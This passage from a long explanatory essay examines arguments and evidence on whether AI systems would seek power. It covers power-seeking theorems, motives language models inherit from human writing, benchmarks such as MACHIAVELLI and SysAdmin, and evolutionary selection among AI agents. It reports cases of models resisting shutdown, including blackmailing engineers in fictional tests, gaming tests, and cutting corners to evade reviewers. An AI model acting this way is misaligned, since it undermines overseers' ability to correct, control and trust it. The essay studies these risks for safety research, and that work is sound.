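With a bonus of 0.5, no number of extra outcomes could raise the probability above one half, because half of the time shutdown would be worth more than 1, and no other outcome can be worth that much.

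None of these calculations includes a dominance drive, so an AI does not need one to have a reason to avoid shutdown. But the strength of that reason depends on how far ahead the agent looks and which goals its training makes likely. The discount factor captures part of what Ngo calls scale. If early AGIs care little about the distant future, as he suggested, the theorems give less reason to expect them to seek power. The theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally, so they can't be used to predict how agentic those AGIs will be.

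### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real agents rarely act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that agents can tend to seek power without acting optimally if they are "retargetable", meaning that changing their goal, or some other setting, can redirect their choice from one set of options to another. Suppose n different swaps of the values in a reward function would each redirect an agent from shutdown to something else, and no two swaps produce the same reward function. Then the reward functions that favour the alternatives outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least n to 1.

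This condition still requires some agency. A garden timer does not meet it, because no setting would make the timer protect its off switch. An agent that often made mistakes could meet it, as long as its goals affected what it did.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered what happens when training narrows down the possible goals. They assume that an agent acquires a goal through reinforcement learning that would have produced the same behaviour in training as the developers' reward. Many goals can do this. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fitted everything the agent had done. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

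Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that the trained agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or continue. How much it values the states it can reach from there was never tested in training. Swapping those values would not change its behaviour in training, so the symmetry argument applies to this part of its goal. If the agent is patient enough and there are n states it could keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training favour avoiding shutdown. This minimum is 3/4 for three such states, as in the example above, and 99% for 99.

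Shutdown looks especially unattractive when the agent can collect the reward for it only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a state forever is worth ten times the reward for a single visit. To prefer shutdown, the agent would therefore need a reward for it more than ten times as large as the reward per step in a state where it could remain from the next step onwards. Turner and colleagues instead let the reward for shutdown continue forever. Neither choice is obviously right for an AI that prefers to be off when people want it off.

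Of the other assumptions Krakovna and Kramar list, the most doubtful are that training selects at random among the compatible goals and that the new situation shares no reachable states with training. A system that had practised accepting shutdown in many settings would probably carry some preference for accepting it into new ones, much like the bonus in the example. Their theorem is therefore more informative about an agent whose training taught it nothing relevant.

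### Turner's doubts about counting goals

Turner later came to think that people were drawing the wrong conclusions from this kind of argument. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) regretted spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems because of a mistaken idea about reinforcement learning. He points out that reward mainly controls how strongly the training algorithm adjusts the network after each action, although researchers often describe a trained agent as trying to maximise it. The adjustments may produce an agent with goals other than maximising reward, or with no consistent goal, so a result about most reward functions does not necessarily apply to most trained agents.

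He also objects to counting possible systems and assuming that training picks one at random. The memo borrows an example from a related essay, in which a neural network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that gives the right answers to those 992 problems gives wrong answers to most of the others. If training had picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost certainly have failed on most new problems, but it could add new numbers. Training strongly favours some solutions over others, for reasons that researchers only partly understand.

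This means that "a trained AI will probably avoid shutdown" does not follow from "most goals favour avoiding shutdown". But it does not show that training favours safe goals. Rewarding an agent for finishing long tasks despite obstacles might strengthen its tendency to keep going, and the danger would then be greater than counting goals suggests.

Turner mainly criticized the idea that language models would start scheming after pretraining and light adjustment from human feedback. He excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous, and he still worried about people turning models into agents and telling them to complete large projects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also concludes that the theorems do not prove that trained systems will inevitably seek power. It considers them relevant because they show how an agent can have reason to seek power without valuing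 power itself.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

An AI with random goals might not pursue power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. He objects to Bostrom's inference that such an agent would probably pursue whatever would be useful for her to have. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, if Sia wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

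Gallow models Sia's desires by assigning a number to each way the world could be, and asks which choices she would be more likely to make if her desires were random. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, gathering resources or improving her own intelligence. The biases he finds may be slight, because he counts a bias towards one of n options whenever the probability that Sia chooses it is above 1/n, even if she would probably choose something else.

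The shutdown example shows the bias towards having more choices. It also favours survival because it treats shutdown as a single outcome with a single value. But the world continues after an AI is shut down, and the AI might care about many of the things that could happen next.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly answers Gallow. After shutdown, an agent can no longer influence anything, so it faces one fixed set of probabilities for how the world will turn out. If it could get the same probabilities by staying on and doing nothing, staying on gives it everything shutdown does and possibly more. An agent with random goals would then be at least as likely to stay on as to shut down, and more likely if staying on offered it anything extra. Tarsney admits that this is somewhat idealised. For example, people might react differently to an AI that sat idle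 than to one that had accepted shutdown.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent would protect its goals. Gallow's results support Bostrom's view that it would. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require this, because abandoning a goal is not the same as failing to pursue a goal one still has. Even if this is correct, the owner of the gardening robot still needs to know whether the robot will interfere with being reprogrammed.

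### Does counting outcomes tell us anything?

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) presents five challenges to the theorems, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) develops the criticism. Thorstad argues that an argument for expecting catastrophe must show that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He notes that money is useful for many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

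Thorstad objects that the theorems concern only an agent's ability to achieve its goals, which an agent could want in order to help humanity or save the whales. Avoiding shutdown is also much less than taking over the world. Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this when they wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others. Tarsney gives an example in which power takes nothing from anyone. Some friends are ordering pizza, and each is so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete control over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer, which is the case that worries people about AI.

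Thorstad challenges the counting itself by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Developers could then prevent trouble simply by offering Dreamland to their agents. If an agent would see that all of Dreamland's states are much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to what agents would choose.

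Suppose the agent in the earlier example must choose between three ordinary outcomes and ten in Dreamland. If all 13 values are independent, it avoids Dreamland with probability 3/13, or about 0.23. If the ten Dreamland outcomes always share a single value, the probability returns to 3/4. The probability therefore depends on how many outcomes differ in ways the agent cares about. Defenders of the theorems can reply that the real world offers far more such differences than shutdown does. That is plausible for many goals, but the reply assumes something about the agent's goals, which the counting was supposed to make unnecessary.

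Thorstad also argues that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if they were rearranged. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these values, 18 would favour a crime, the same proportion that favours staying on in the shutdown example. His upbringing did not assign his values at random, so this proportion does not show that he came close to being a criminal. He expects that training will not assign a capable AI's values at random either.

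This is a strong objection to inferring an AI's behaviour from the number of possible goals. Thorstad's evidence that training will produce good values is weaker. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research. Its answer shows that it understood what people would want, but an agent could act differently during a long task from how it says it would act. Thorstad's critics could also point out that understanding an instruction is different from caring about it.

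### When power has no clear ranking

Tarsney accepts that these criticisms expose real gaps and tries to identify what is still true. He replaces Turner's repeated rewards with decision trees that end in outcomes, so the agent can rank those outcomes in any order. He still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, although he doubts the argument that highly optimised agents must do so.

In his model, a position gives an agent more power if it offers a wider range of possible probabilities over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than the other. If the first position expands the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

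Tarsney proves that when a choice involves giving up some possibilities to gain others, as most real choices do, no complete ranking of power can predict what an agent with random goals will do. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. One position lets it rule out any one of them, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

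An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, because it can eliminate that outcome there. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. Neither position gives every kind of agent more power. To predict which one an AI will choose, we need to know something about how its goals arose.

Tarsney expects the argument to be more useful for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would attract most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects were already excellent or they would have to give up a great deal to seek it. He allows that an AI might be strongly averse to seeking power, in which case the prospect of a large gain would no longer guarantee that it tried.

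The first AGIs probably could not gain nearly absolute power if they had capable rivals and people could stop them. Tarsney notes that in a world with many competing agents, seeking power usually carries great risks and closes off attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. Humans have always lived in such a world, which may help explain why so many intelligent people never try to rule it.

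## From 2022: what language models take over from human writing

To predict whether an AI would seek power, we need some idea of where its goals come from. A language model's goals come largely from human writing, and the writers had the motives that evolution gave them. So even if natural selection made humans ambitious, an AI with no evolutionary past could acquire ambition and other evolved traits by learning to predict people who have them.

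*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a small example of this. When someone asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it explained that "our ancestors" evolved to seek it out. The model has no ancestors, but it learned to write from people and used the phrase as they would.

### How a trait gets from text into behaviour

Pretraining data contains a vast number of sentences about people who want things. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reproduce a story that one of the company's models completed after pretraining alone. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, not knowing that he wants it himself. David protects his own ambitions by writing a lukewarm reference. To assign that ending a high probability, the network needs some representation of what David wants, what Linda knows and how he could hurt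 her chances.

At this point, the model might know about ambition only as a historian does. In *Foom & Doom 2*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains why language models can also imitate what they learn to predict. A person can predict a scheming colleague's next move without any urge to copy it. But a pretrained language model's output is its prediction, so once it has learned what a schemer would write next, it can write like one.

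The model then needs only a context that calls for such a character. If a prompt contains the first half of a usurper's speech, the likeliest continuation is the second half. Developers use the same mechanism to make an assistant. They give the model a dialogue between a user and a helpful AI, let it write the AI's lines, and then use post-training to make those lines more helpful. The ambitious characters may remain in the network, but the usual context no longer calls for them.

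The model therefore inherits a repertoire of motives and plans rather than a single drive. The motives appear in different proportions than they do in human life, because people write more about conquerors than about the many people who never tried to conquer anything. The repertoire also includes plans that span centuries. Natural selection could not have favoured these plans directly, but people have described them at length, so a model can learn about them without first having a desire for status that grows into them.

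### A part with no actor behind it

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot's apparent wishes belong to a character it is playing. They compare the underlying model to an improviser who has not settled on one character in advance. For example, a chatbot playing twenty questions may say it has thought of an object. If the user gives up and asks for the answer, it names something that fits all its replies, but if the user regenerates that answer, it may name a different object that also fits. The chatbot never chose an object at the start, and Shanahan and colleagues think the model similarly never commits to one character.

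Shanahan and colleagues apply this account to self-preservation. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his, because it had "a duty to serve the users of Bing Chat". Most characters who say "I" in the training text are human, and humans want to live. Films such as *The Terminator* provide another character to play, a machine that attacks people to protect itself. Shanahan and colleagues do not think there is an entity with its own agenda behind such statements.

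They do not find this very reassuring. If a chatbot that can send email or use a bank account steals someone's money, the victim is no better off because the thief was only a character. They also limit their account mainly to models trained without reinforcement learning, and say it is unclear how reinforcement learning affects the distinction between the model and its characters.

The role-play account gives some reason to doubt that an inherited wish for power would last. A character persists only while the context supports it, so a chatbot that plays a tyrant in one conversation need not do so in the next. Seizing power over years would require the same character to return each day with the same plan. Developers can supply some of that continuity by giving an agent a long-term memory, which adds notes from earlier sessions to its current context.

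### What models said about survival and power

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues tested the preferences that language models express in their answers. They used language models to write many of the questions, then compared answers from models of different sizes and with different amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reuses and describes the set of questions on survival. Each question presents a situation, such as an impending shutdown, and offers a choice of answers, one of which expresses a preference for self-preservation. The score is how often a model picks that answer.

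The output of larger models expressed a stronger desire to gather resources and keep their current goals. More training on human feedback increased the stated preference for avoiding shutdown.

The effect of size fits the idea of inheritance through text, because larger models are better at imitating people. The effect of feedback is harder to explain by imitation alone, since feedback was meant to make the model a better assistant. Bing Chat's reply suggests one explanation, which is that a character devoted to serving users has a reason to stay switched on, whether or not it shares the human fear of death. Feedback might strengthen that devotion and therefore the reason to stay on. This would be instrumental convergence, arising from the goals of a character that training had selected.

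These questionnaires measure what models say, which may differ from what they would do. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) had a small model choose between "keep" and "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper treats a preference for "keep" as a pattern in the answers, not as proof of a motive to survive.

### Power in text games

In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark based on what agents choose rather than what they say they want. It has 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene, the player chooses from a list of actions, and labels record whether an action involves deception, killing, stealing and so on. The benchmark scores power by adding up the player's effects on physical energy, money, people's well-being and social standing.

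Pan and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-4 and agents trained by reinforcement learning to score points. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the comparison on ten of the games with a much weaker language model, Llama 2 7B. The power scores below are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

| Agent | Game points | Power |
|---|---|---|
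| Random choices | 11.98 | 100 |
| Language model told to reach the game's goals | 12.84 | 100.96 |
| Language model also told to behave ethically | 12.39 | 99.35 |
| Agent trained for points | 29.67 | 163.67 |
| Agent trained for points, with a penalty for harm | 27.65 | 106.31 |

The agent that learned from rewards gained far more power than the language model, which learned mainly from human writing. We would expect the opposite if human writing were the main source of power-seeking. But the language model barely outscored random play, so it may have lacked the skill to pursue any goal, and its results don't show how a more capable model would behave.

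The penalty for harm is more informative, because with it the agent lost most of its extra power but kept 93% of its points. Much of that power was therefore unnecessary for a good score, even though training for points alone had produced it. The game writers also influenced this result by deciding which actions earned points. If their stories reward an ambitious hero, an agent can learn ambitious behaviour from the scoring without modelling why people find such heroes interesting.

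### Newer models

Capable recent models usually do not grab power when an ordinary job gives them the chance. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven frontier models in charge of a simulated Linux computer for 2,800 tasks in total. Each run was one continuous session of ten tasks, so a model could remember its earlier failures and prepare for later tasks. A model that had to set up secure remote access, for example, could also add a key that would let it back in as the most privileged user.

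In some conditions, the model received a warning that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. Other language models judged the transcripts, and Azarm and colleagues used human ratings to correct for the judges' errors. The corrected rate of power-seeking was low, between 0 and about 5% depending on the model. When prompts explicitly told models to seek power, the judges caught every case, so the method could detect such behaviour.

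Azarm and colleagues found that models gamed the tests or resisted changes to their goals more often than they sought power. Models probably learn to game tests from rewards rather than from biographies of ambitious people. The low rates of power-seeking don't rule out a model that behaves well in routine work and badly when the stakes are higher.

Training in a particular character can change how models respond to statements about power. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compared models trained to be virtuous, models trained to be subordinate, and other models on whether they agreed with statements expressing a desire for power, wealth, greater abilities or independence from human oversight. The virtuous models gave the riskiest answers and the subordinate ones by far the least risky, but the subordinate models were consistently less safe in another part of the evaluation.

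The test also counted a willingness to defend one's opinions against human authorities as a risk. Many people would consider that part of good character, and it is closer to the love of autonomy that anthropologists and psychologists find in humans than to a wish to dominate. An AI that picks up admirable human traits could therefore be harder to control even if it has no greater wish to dominate.

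### How training selects a character

Marks and colleagues propose an explanation for why training a network to have one trait can also give it others. In their "persona selection model", pretraining teaches the network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about the Assistant's character, so the network becomes more likely to simulate the sort of character who would give the answer in that example.

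A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a network gives a 95% probability to the Assistant being honest and 5% to its being malicious. An honest programmer would slip a security flaw into a user's code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. Training then presents an example in which the Assistant inserts such a flaw. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is malicious rises to

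0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72

A second example raises the probability above 99%. If the user had asked for a flawed program, perhaps to teach a class about security, both characters would have written one, so the probability would have stayed at 5%.

Experiments have found both effects. Models trained to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This broader change did not occur when the prompts in the training examples requested insecure code. The calculation is only a rough guide, because Marks and colleagues consider it too strong to say that all post-training works by updating the probabilities of existing characters.

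These altered models often give answers that are close to caricature. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models trained narrowly on trivia answered questions about what they would do if nobody controlled them. The goals they described included world domination, personal power and self-preservation. Training on trivia does not reward any of these goals, so the natural explanation is that it brought out a villain role the models could already produce.

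There is also evidence from models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger after harmful narrow training. The same pattern responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and adjusting it increased or reduced the harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues (2025) found that models represent the ordinary Assistant close to helpful, professional human characters. If that is typical, the default character is more like a consultant than someone who seeks dominance, though many consultants are ambitious too.

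Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment. This is close to the reverse of the evolutionary argument, according to which AI would lack those traits. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely characters explain what models do. The possibilities range from a network that only simulates the Assistant to one that has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them.

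One of their experiments gives a slight hint that the model has goals even when it isn't writing the Assistant's lines. In the prompt, a user was about to flip a coin to choose between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 liked and one it disliked. The Assistant's preferences affected how the model continued the user's text. It wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over a set of such prompts, the version without post-training showed no clear preference.

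### Changing what models read about AI

If models learn how to behave from characters in text, changing the text should change their behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models from scratch. The models had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and were trained on about 550 billion words or word fragments. The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and a second on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including stories about evil machines. They trained two others on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

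The researchers then presented the models with situations an AI might face, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The extra documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations in the extra documents | Other situations |
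|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Stories about bad AI had a smaller effect than the title of the research might suggest. The model that read extra examples of misbehaviour chose the bad action no more often than random guessing would (50%), and those examples had no effect in situations they did not cover. Good examples made a large difference in both covered and uncovered situations, perhaps because many of them described an AI considering the harmful option and explaining why it rejected it.

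Post-training changed these effects. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the one trained on extra examples of good behaviour chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on text about misbehaviour also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

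The filter matters to the evolutionary argument because it removed text about AI but left the much larger record of human ambition. The filtered model still chose the bad action in 22% to 31% of cases. It could have learned some of this behavior from human characters, but it could also have been confused by unfamiliar questions because it was small. Removing ambitious humans from the training text would separate these explanations, but it would also remove most of history and literature.

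Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion about its own systems. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic said it believed the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better (statement reproduced in Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

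Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a summary of the research, reports that training Claude on stories about admirable AIs and on documents describing the character it should have improved its behaviour on tests very different from those texts. Training on examples of good behaviour was often not enough, and teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others was more effective. The fact that good stories helped does not prove that bad stories caused the blackmail, because good stories could also counteract a tendency that came from somewhere else. Together with the controlled experiment by Tice and colleagues, these results are good evidence that the text a model is trained on affects what it does when it has a chance to gain or keep power.

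### The restraint that comes with imitation

Byrnes has the opposite worry. Human writing also contains the sympathy and respect for norms that evolution gave people, and he thinks this is why models behave decently. People who are kind in internet text are usually not planning to betray someone later, so a model that imitates them will usually stay kind when circumstances change.

Reward alone does not produce this restraint. Byrnes imagines someone without social instincts who sees a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds, but won't want to queue unless they already want ice cream. Most people would also feel some pull to fit in, or sympathy if Ahmed looked sad. A system that learned only from reward could understand all of Ahmed's feelings and treat them as facts to exploit.

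He uses invented figures for a difficult proof to estimate how much each stage of training contributes. A network with random weights might produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on feedback to 1%, and training on tasks with checkable answers to 30%. One way to compare the stages is to count how many times each doubles the probability. Pretraining doubles it about 156 times and the later stages together about 8 times, so pretraining accounts for about 95% of the doublings.

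That comparison shows why current models still resemble people, but it can make post-training look less important than it is. In the same example, those last 8 doublings raise a proof's frequency from once in a thousand attempts to nearly once in three. Training could similarly make a ruthless strategy common if the model already uses it occasionally.

Byrnes thinks this may already be happening. Training on human feedback removes rude and incoherent behaviour, but it cannot distinguish real kindness from kindness that would end once betrayal became advantageous. Training on checkable tasks then favours whatever succeeds, which can include lying and cheating. He suggests that developers may be making models more competent but less decent, and is unsure whether better training could avoid the loss entirely. The finding that models game tests more often than they grab power in *SysAdmin* could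 reflect an early stage of this process, but it could also result from a few badly designed rewards.

Marks and colleagues provide some evidence against a rapid loss of human traits. Although post-training grew substantially during 2025, they did not find that thinking of models as characters became less useful for predicting the models' behaviour. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and they accept that much more training could produce goals that belong to no character. Reinforcement learning can produce skilled pursuit of a goal with no human example to copy, as it did in networks that learned Go entirely by playing themselves.

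Byrnes is most worried about a future kind of AI that would learn as he thinks brains do, through reinforcement learning and without imitating text. It wouldn't have David's ambition or a conscience unless its designers built them in. He thinks human compassion comes from a part of the brain's reward system roughly equivalent to a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, and that nobody yet knows how to write that code for a machine.

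### How human do safe motives have to be?

Losing human traits would matter less if an AI could be safe without them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this possibility in an essay on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AI a messy set of strange drives, and that a powerful system acting on them would be catastrophic. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, agrees that the drives may well be strange but thinks safety requires less than Yudkowsky and Soares assume.

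If an AI were going to remake the world according to its long-term goals, even a small flaw in them could be disastrous. But an AI that follows instructions mostly needs to reject certain actions, such as deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown. It could do so for reasons no human would recognise. Carlsmith compares this to software that classifies photographs reliably in normal use, even though it gets odd images wrong that a person never would.

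He distinguishes an AI's ambition, which is how much it wants the power that misbehaviour would bring, from its inhibition, which is how averse it is to the misbehaviour itself. He also considers how content it is with its legitimate options and how much it fears failure. An AI that inherited a lot of ambition from text could still be safe if its inhibitions were strong enough, while one with very little ambition could be dangerous if it had no inhibitions and misbehaviour were easy.

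Pretraining helps with inhibition because a model learns what people mean by honesty and harm before developers start to shape its goals. Natural selection could not make early humans desire genetic fitness itself, because they had no concept of it. Carlsmith grants that an AI can understand honesty without caring about it. He also allows that an AI with ambitious goals might find a harmful plan that its inhibitions do not cover, as Russell's coffee robot might lock the kitchen door if pressing the button were forbidden. Strange motives make such gaps harder to predict, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people.

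### What is left of the premise

In the literal sense, language models never evolved to seek dominance, because none had ancestors who competed for mates or rank. But it doesn't follow that they will lack the traits such competition produced in humans, because pretraining selects for a working model of ambition.

Learning from human writing affects a model's skill and agency more clearly than its desires. A model that can continue a story about David has learned something about rivalry, and an agent can reuse patterns from characters who plan, adapt and pursue distant goals. Marks and colleagues think the ability to simulate such characters gives a model a flexible way to pursue many kinds of goals. Whether the model also acts as though it wants power depends on which character its training and instructions bring out, and the low rates in *SysAdmin* suggest that the usual character seldom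 acts that way.

The evolutionary argument applies better to a system that learns without human text, such as a network that masters Go by playing itself. Such a system would not pick up the desire for status found in human writing. If it became generally intelligent, it would also lack the scruples found there, and any interest in power would depend on what its rewards had taught it to pursue.

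## From 2023: whether AI systems face selection of their own

Training rewards only partly determine how AI systems behave. Developers also train many versions, release some and build later ones from those that did well, while customers keep some agents and drop others. If these choices amount to natural selection, AI systems could acquire some of the traits that competition gave humans. The evolutionary argument assumes that AI development exerts little of the selection pressure that made humans ambitious, and that assumption would then be false.

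In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks predicted that AI systems would probably face selection of their own and that the most influential AI agents would be selfish as a result.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Hendrycks relies on a definition from the biologist Richard Lewontin, under which natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The definition does not mention genes, so it can apply to ideas and products as well as to animals.

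Hendrycks expects AI agents to vary because companies and armies will adapt them to different jobs and give them different rules. Later agents will resemble earlier ones because developers reuse designs and training data and imitate their rivals' products. Exact copying isn't necessary. For example, after Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, Microsoft built a browser on the same underlying technology. The third condition holds because businesses will make more copies of the agents that serve them best.

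He also expects AI to evolve much faster than animals do, with millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. The number depends on what counts as a generation. A company needs months to train a new flagship model, but anyone can rewrite an agent's instructions in seconds.

### From selection to selfishness

Hendrycks then argues that selection would favour selfish agents. He compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will sometimes earn more for its owner. Competitors will then copy it or lose business. Similarly, an agent that staff cannot easily do without will outlast one they can switch off without trouble, even if neither cares about surviving.

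Even a slight advantage can add up. Suppose half of all agents obey the law strictly and half cut corners, and firms make 5% more copies of the corner-cutters in each generation. The ratio of corner-cutters to law-abiding agents then grows by 5% per generation, reaching about 130 to 1 after 100 generations.

Natural selection has also produced much cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that AI cooperation would extend to people. Animals often help others that are likely to return the favour, and people may have little to offer an AI that is better than they are at everything.

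Kin selection could make matters worse by favouring AIs that help their own copies and ignore people. A gene for helping relatives spreads if the recipient's benefit, multiplied by the two animals' relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so the recipient must gain more than twice what the helper loses. Relatedness would be 1 between exact copies of an AI and about 0 between an AI and a person. By the same rule, identical copies would gain little by fighting each other for rank. Rivalry would be stronger between models from different developers, whereas much of human ambition evolved through competition within groups.

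Hendrycks uses "selfish" unusually broadly, to describe behaviour that spreads an AI's own information, often at others' expense, whatever the AI intends. An AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, even includes AIs that help people develop more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand. A perfectly obedient research assistant could do that, so Hendrycks could be right that selfish AIs will spread even if they have no dominance drive.

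### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that the conditions are minimal. Dog breeding meets them too, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing, which has made many breeds meek and obedient.

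Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad one to show that AI will undergo selection, then predicts selfishness as though the selection were blind, with nobody choosing which traits to keep. Hendrycks sets the distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. They reply that it is crucial for predicting what kind of AI will result.

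They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to explain how evolution can be more or less Darwinian. It places evolving populations along several dimensions, including how faithfully parents pass on their traits, whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck, and how smoothly success varies as traits change. Smoothness matters because a lineage can improve through many small steps only if small changes tend to have small effects.

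Boudry and Friederich add other contrasts between AI and typical natural selection. Animals inherit almost everything from their parents, but AI developers constantly borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent mix. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once. Most importantly, people with some foresight choose both which changes to try and which systems to keep.

These philosophers call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI meets that standard because developers decide which systems to train and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models. But a domesticated population can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI weapons by keeping the most lethal versions.

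Suppose the developers in the example of the corner-cutting agents act as breeders, finding and withdrawing a share c of the corner-cutters in each generation. The ratio of corner-cutters to law-abiding agents is then multiplied by 1.05 × (1 − c) each generation, so it shrinks if c is above about 4.8%. If developers caught one in ten, the ratio would halve roughly every 12 generations, but if they caught one in fifty, it would double about every 24. Whether domestication works therefore depends on how much of an advantage misbehaviour gives and how often developers notice it.

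Withdrawing the agents that get caught also favours those that are harder to catch. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide selfish motives only if it already had them, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good answer to stories about scheming, but misbehaviour can also go unnoticed when an agent isn't trying to hide it. For example, a coding agent might cut corners only in parts of a program that reviewers rarely read. If developers withdraw agents that cut corners elsewhere, this one will spread.

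Boudry and Friederich concede that blind selection could take over, as it does when domestic animals go feral, if AIs began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. They agree with Hendrycks that the resulting systems might seek dominance and fiercely resist being switched off.

They do not think every loss of human control would lead to this. An AI that redesigned itself would choose its own changes, so the process would not be blind. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) similarly separates selection among existing models from the inheritance of learned improvements, and treats evolution as agent-directed when the agents control where to search for improvements. But foresight makes such a process safe only if the AI already has acceptable goals, because an AI with dangerous goals would use the same foresight to preserve them.

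### Foxes bred to be tame

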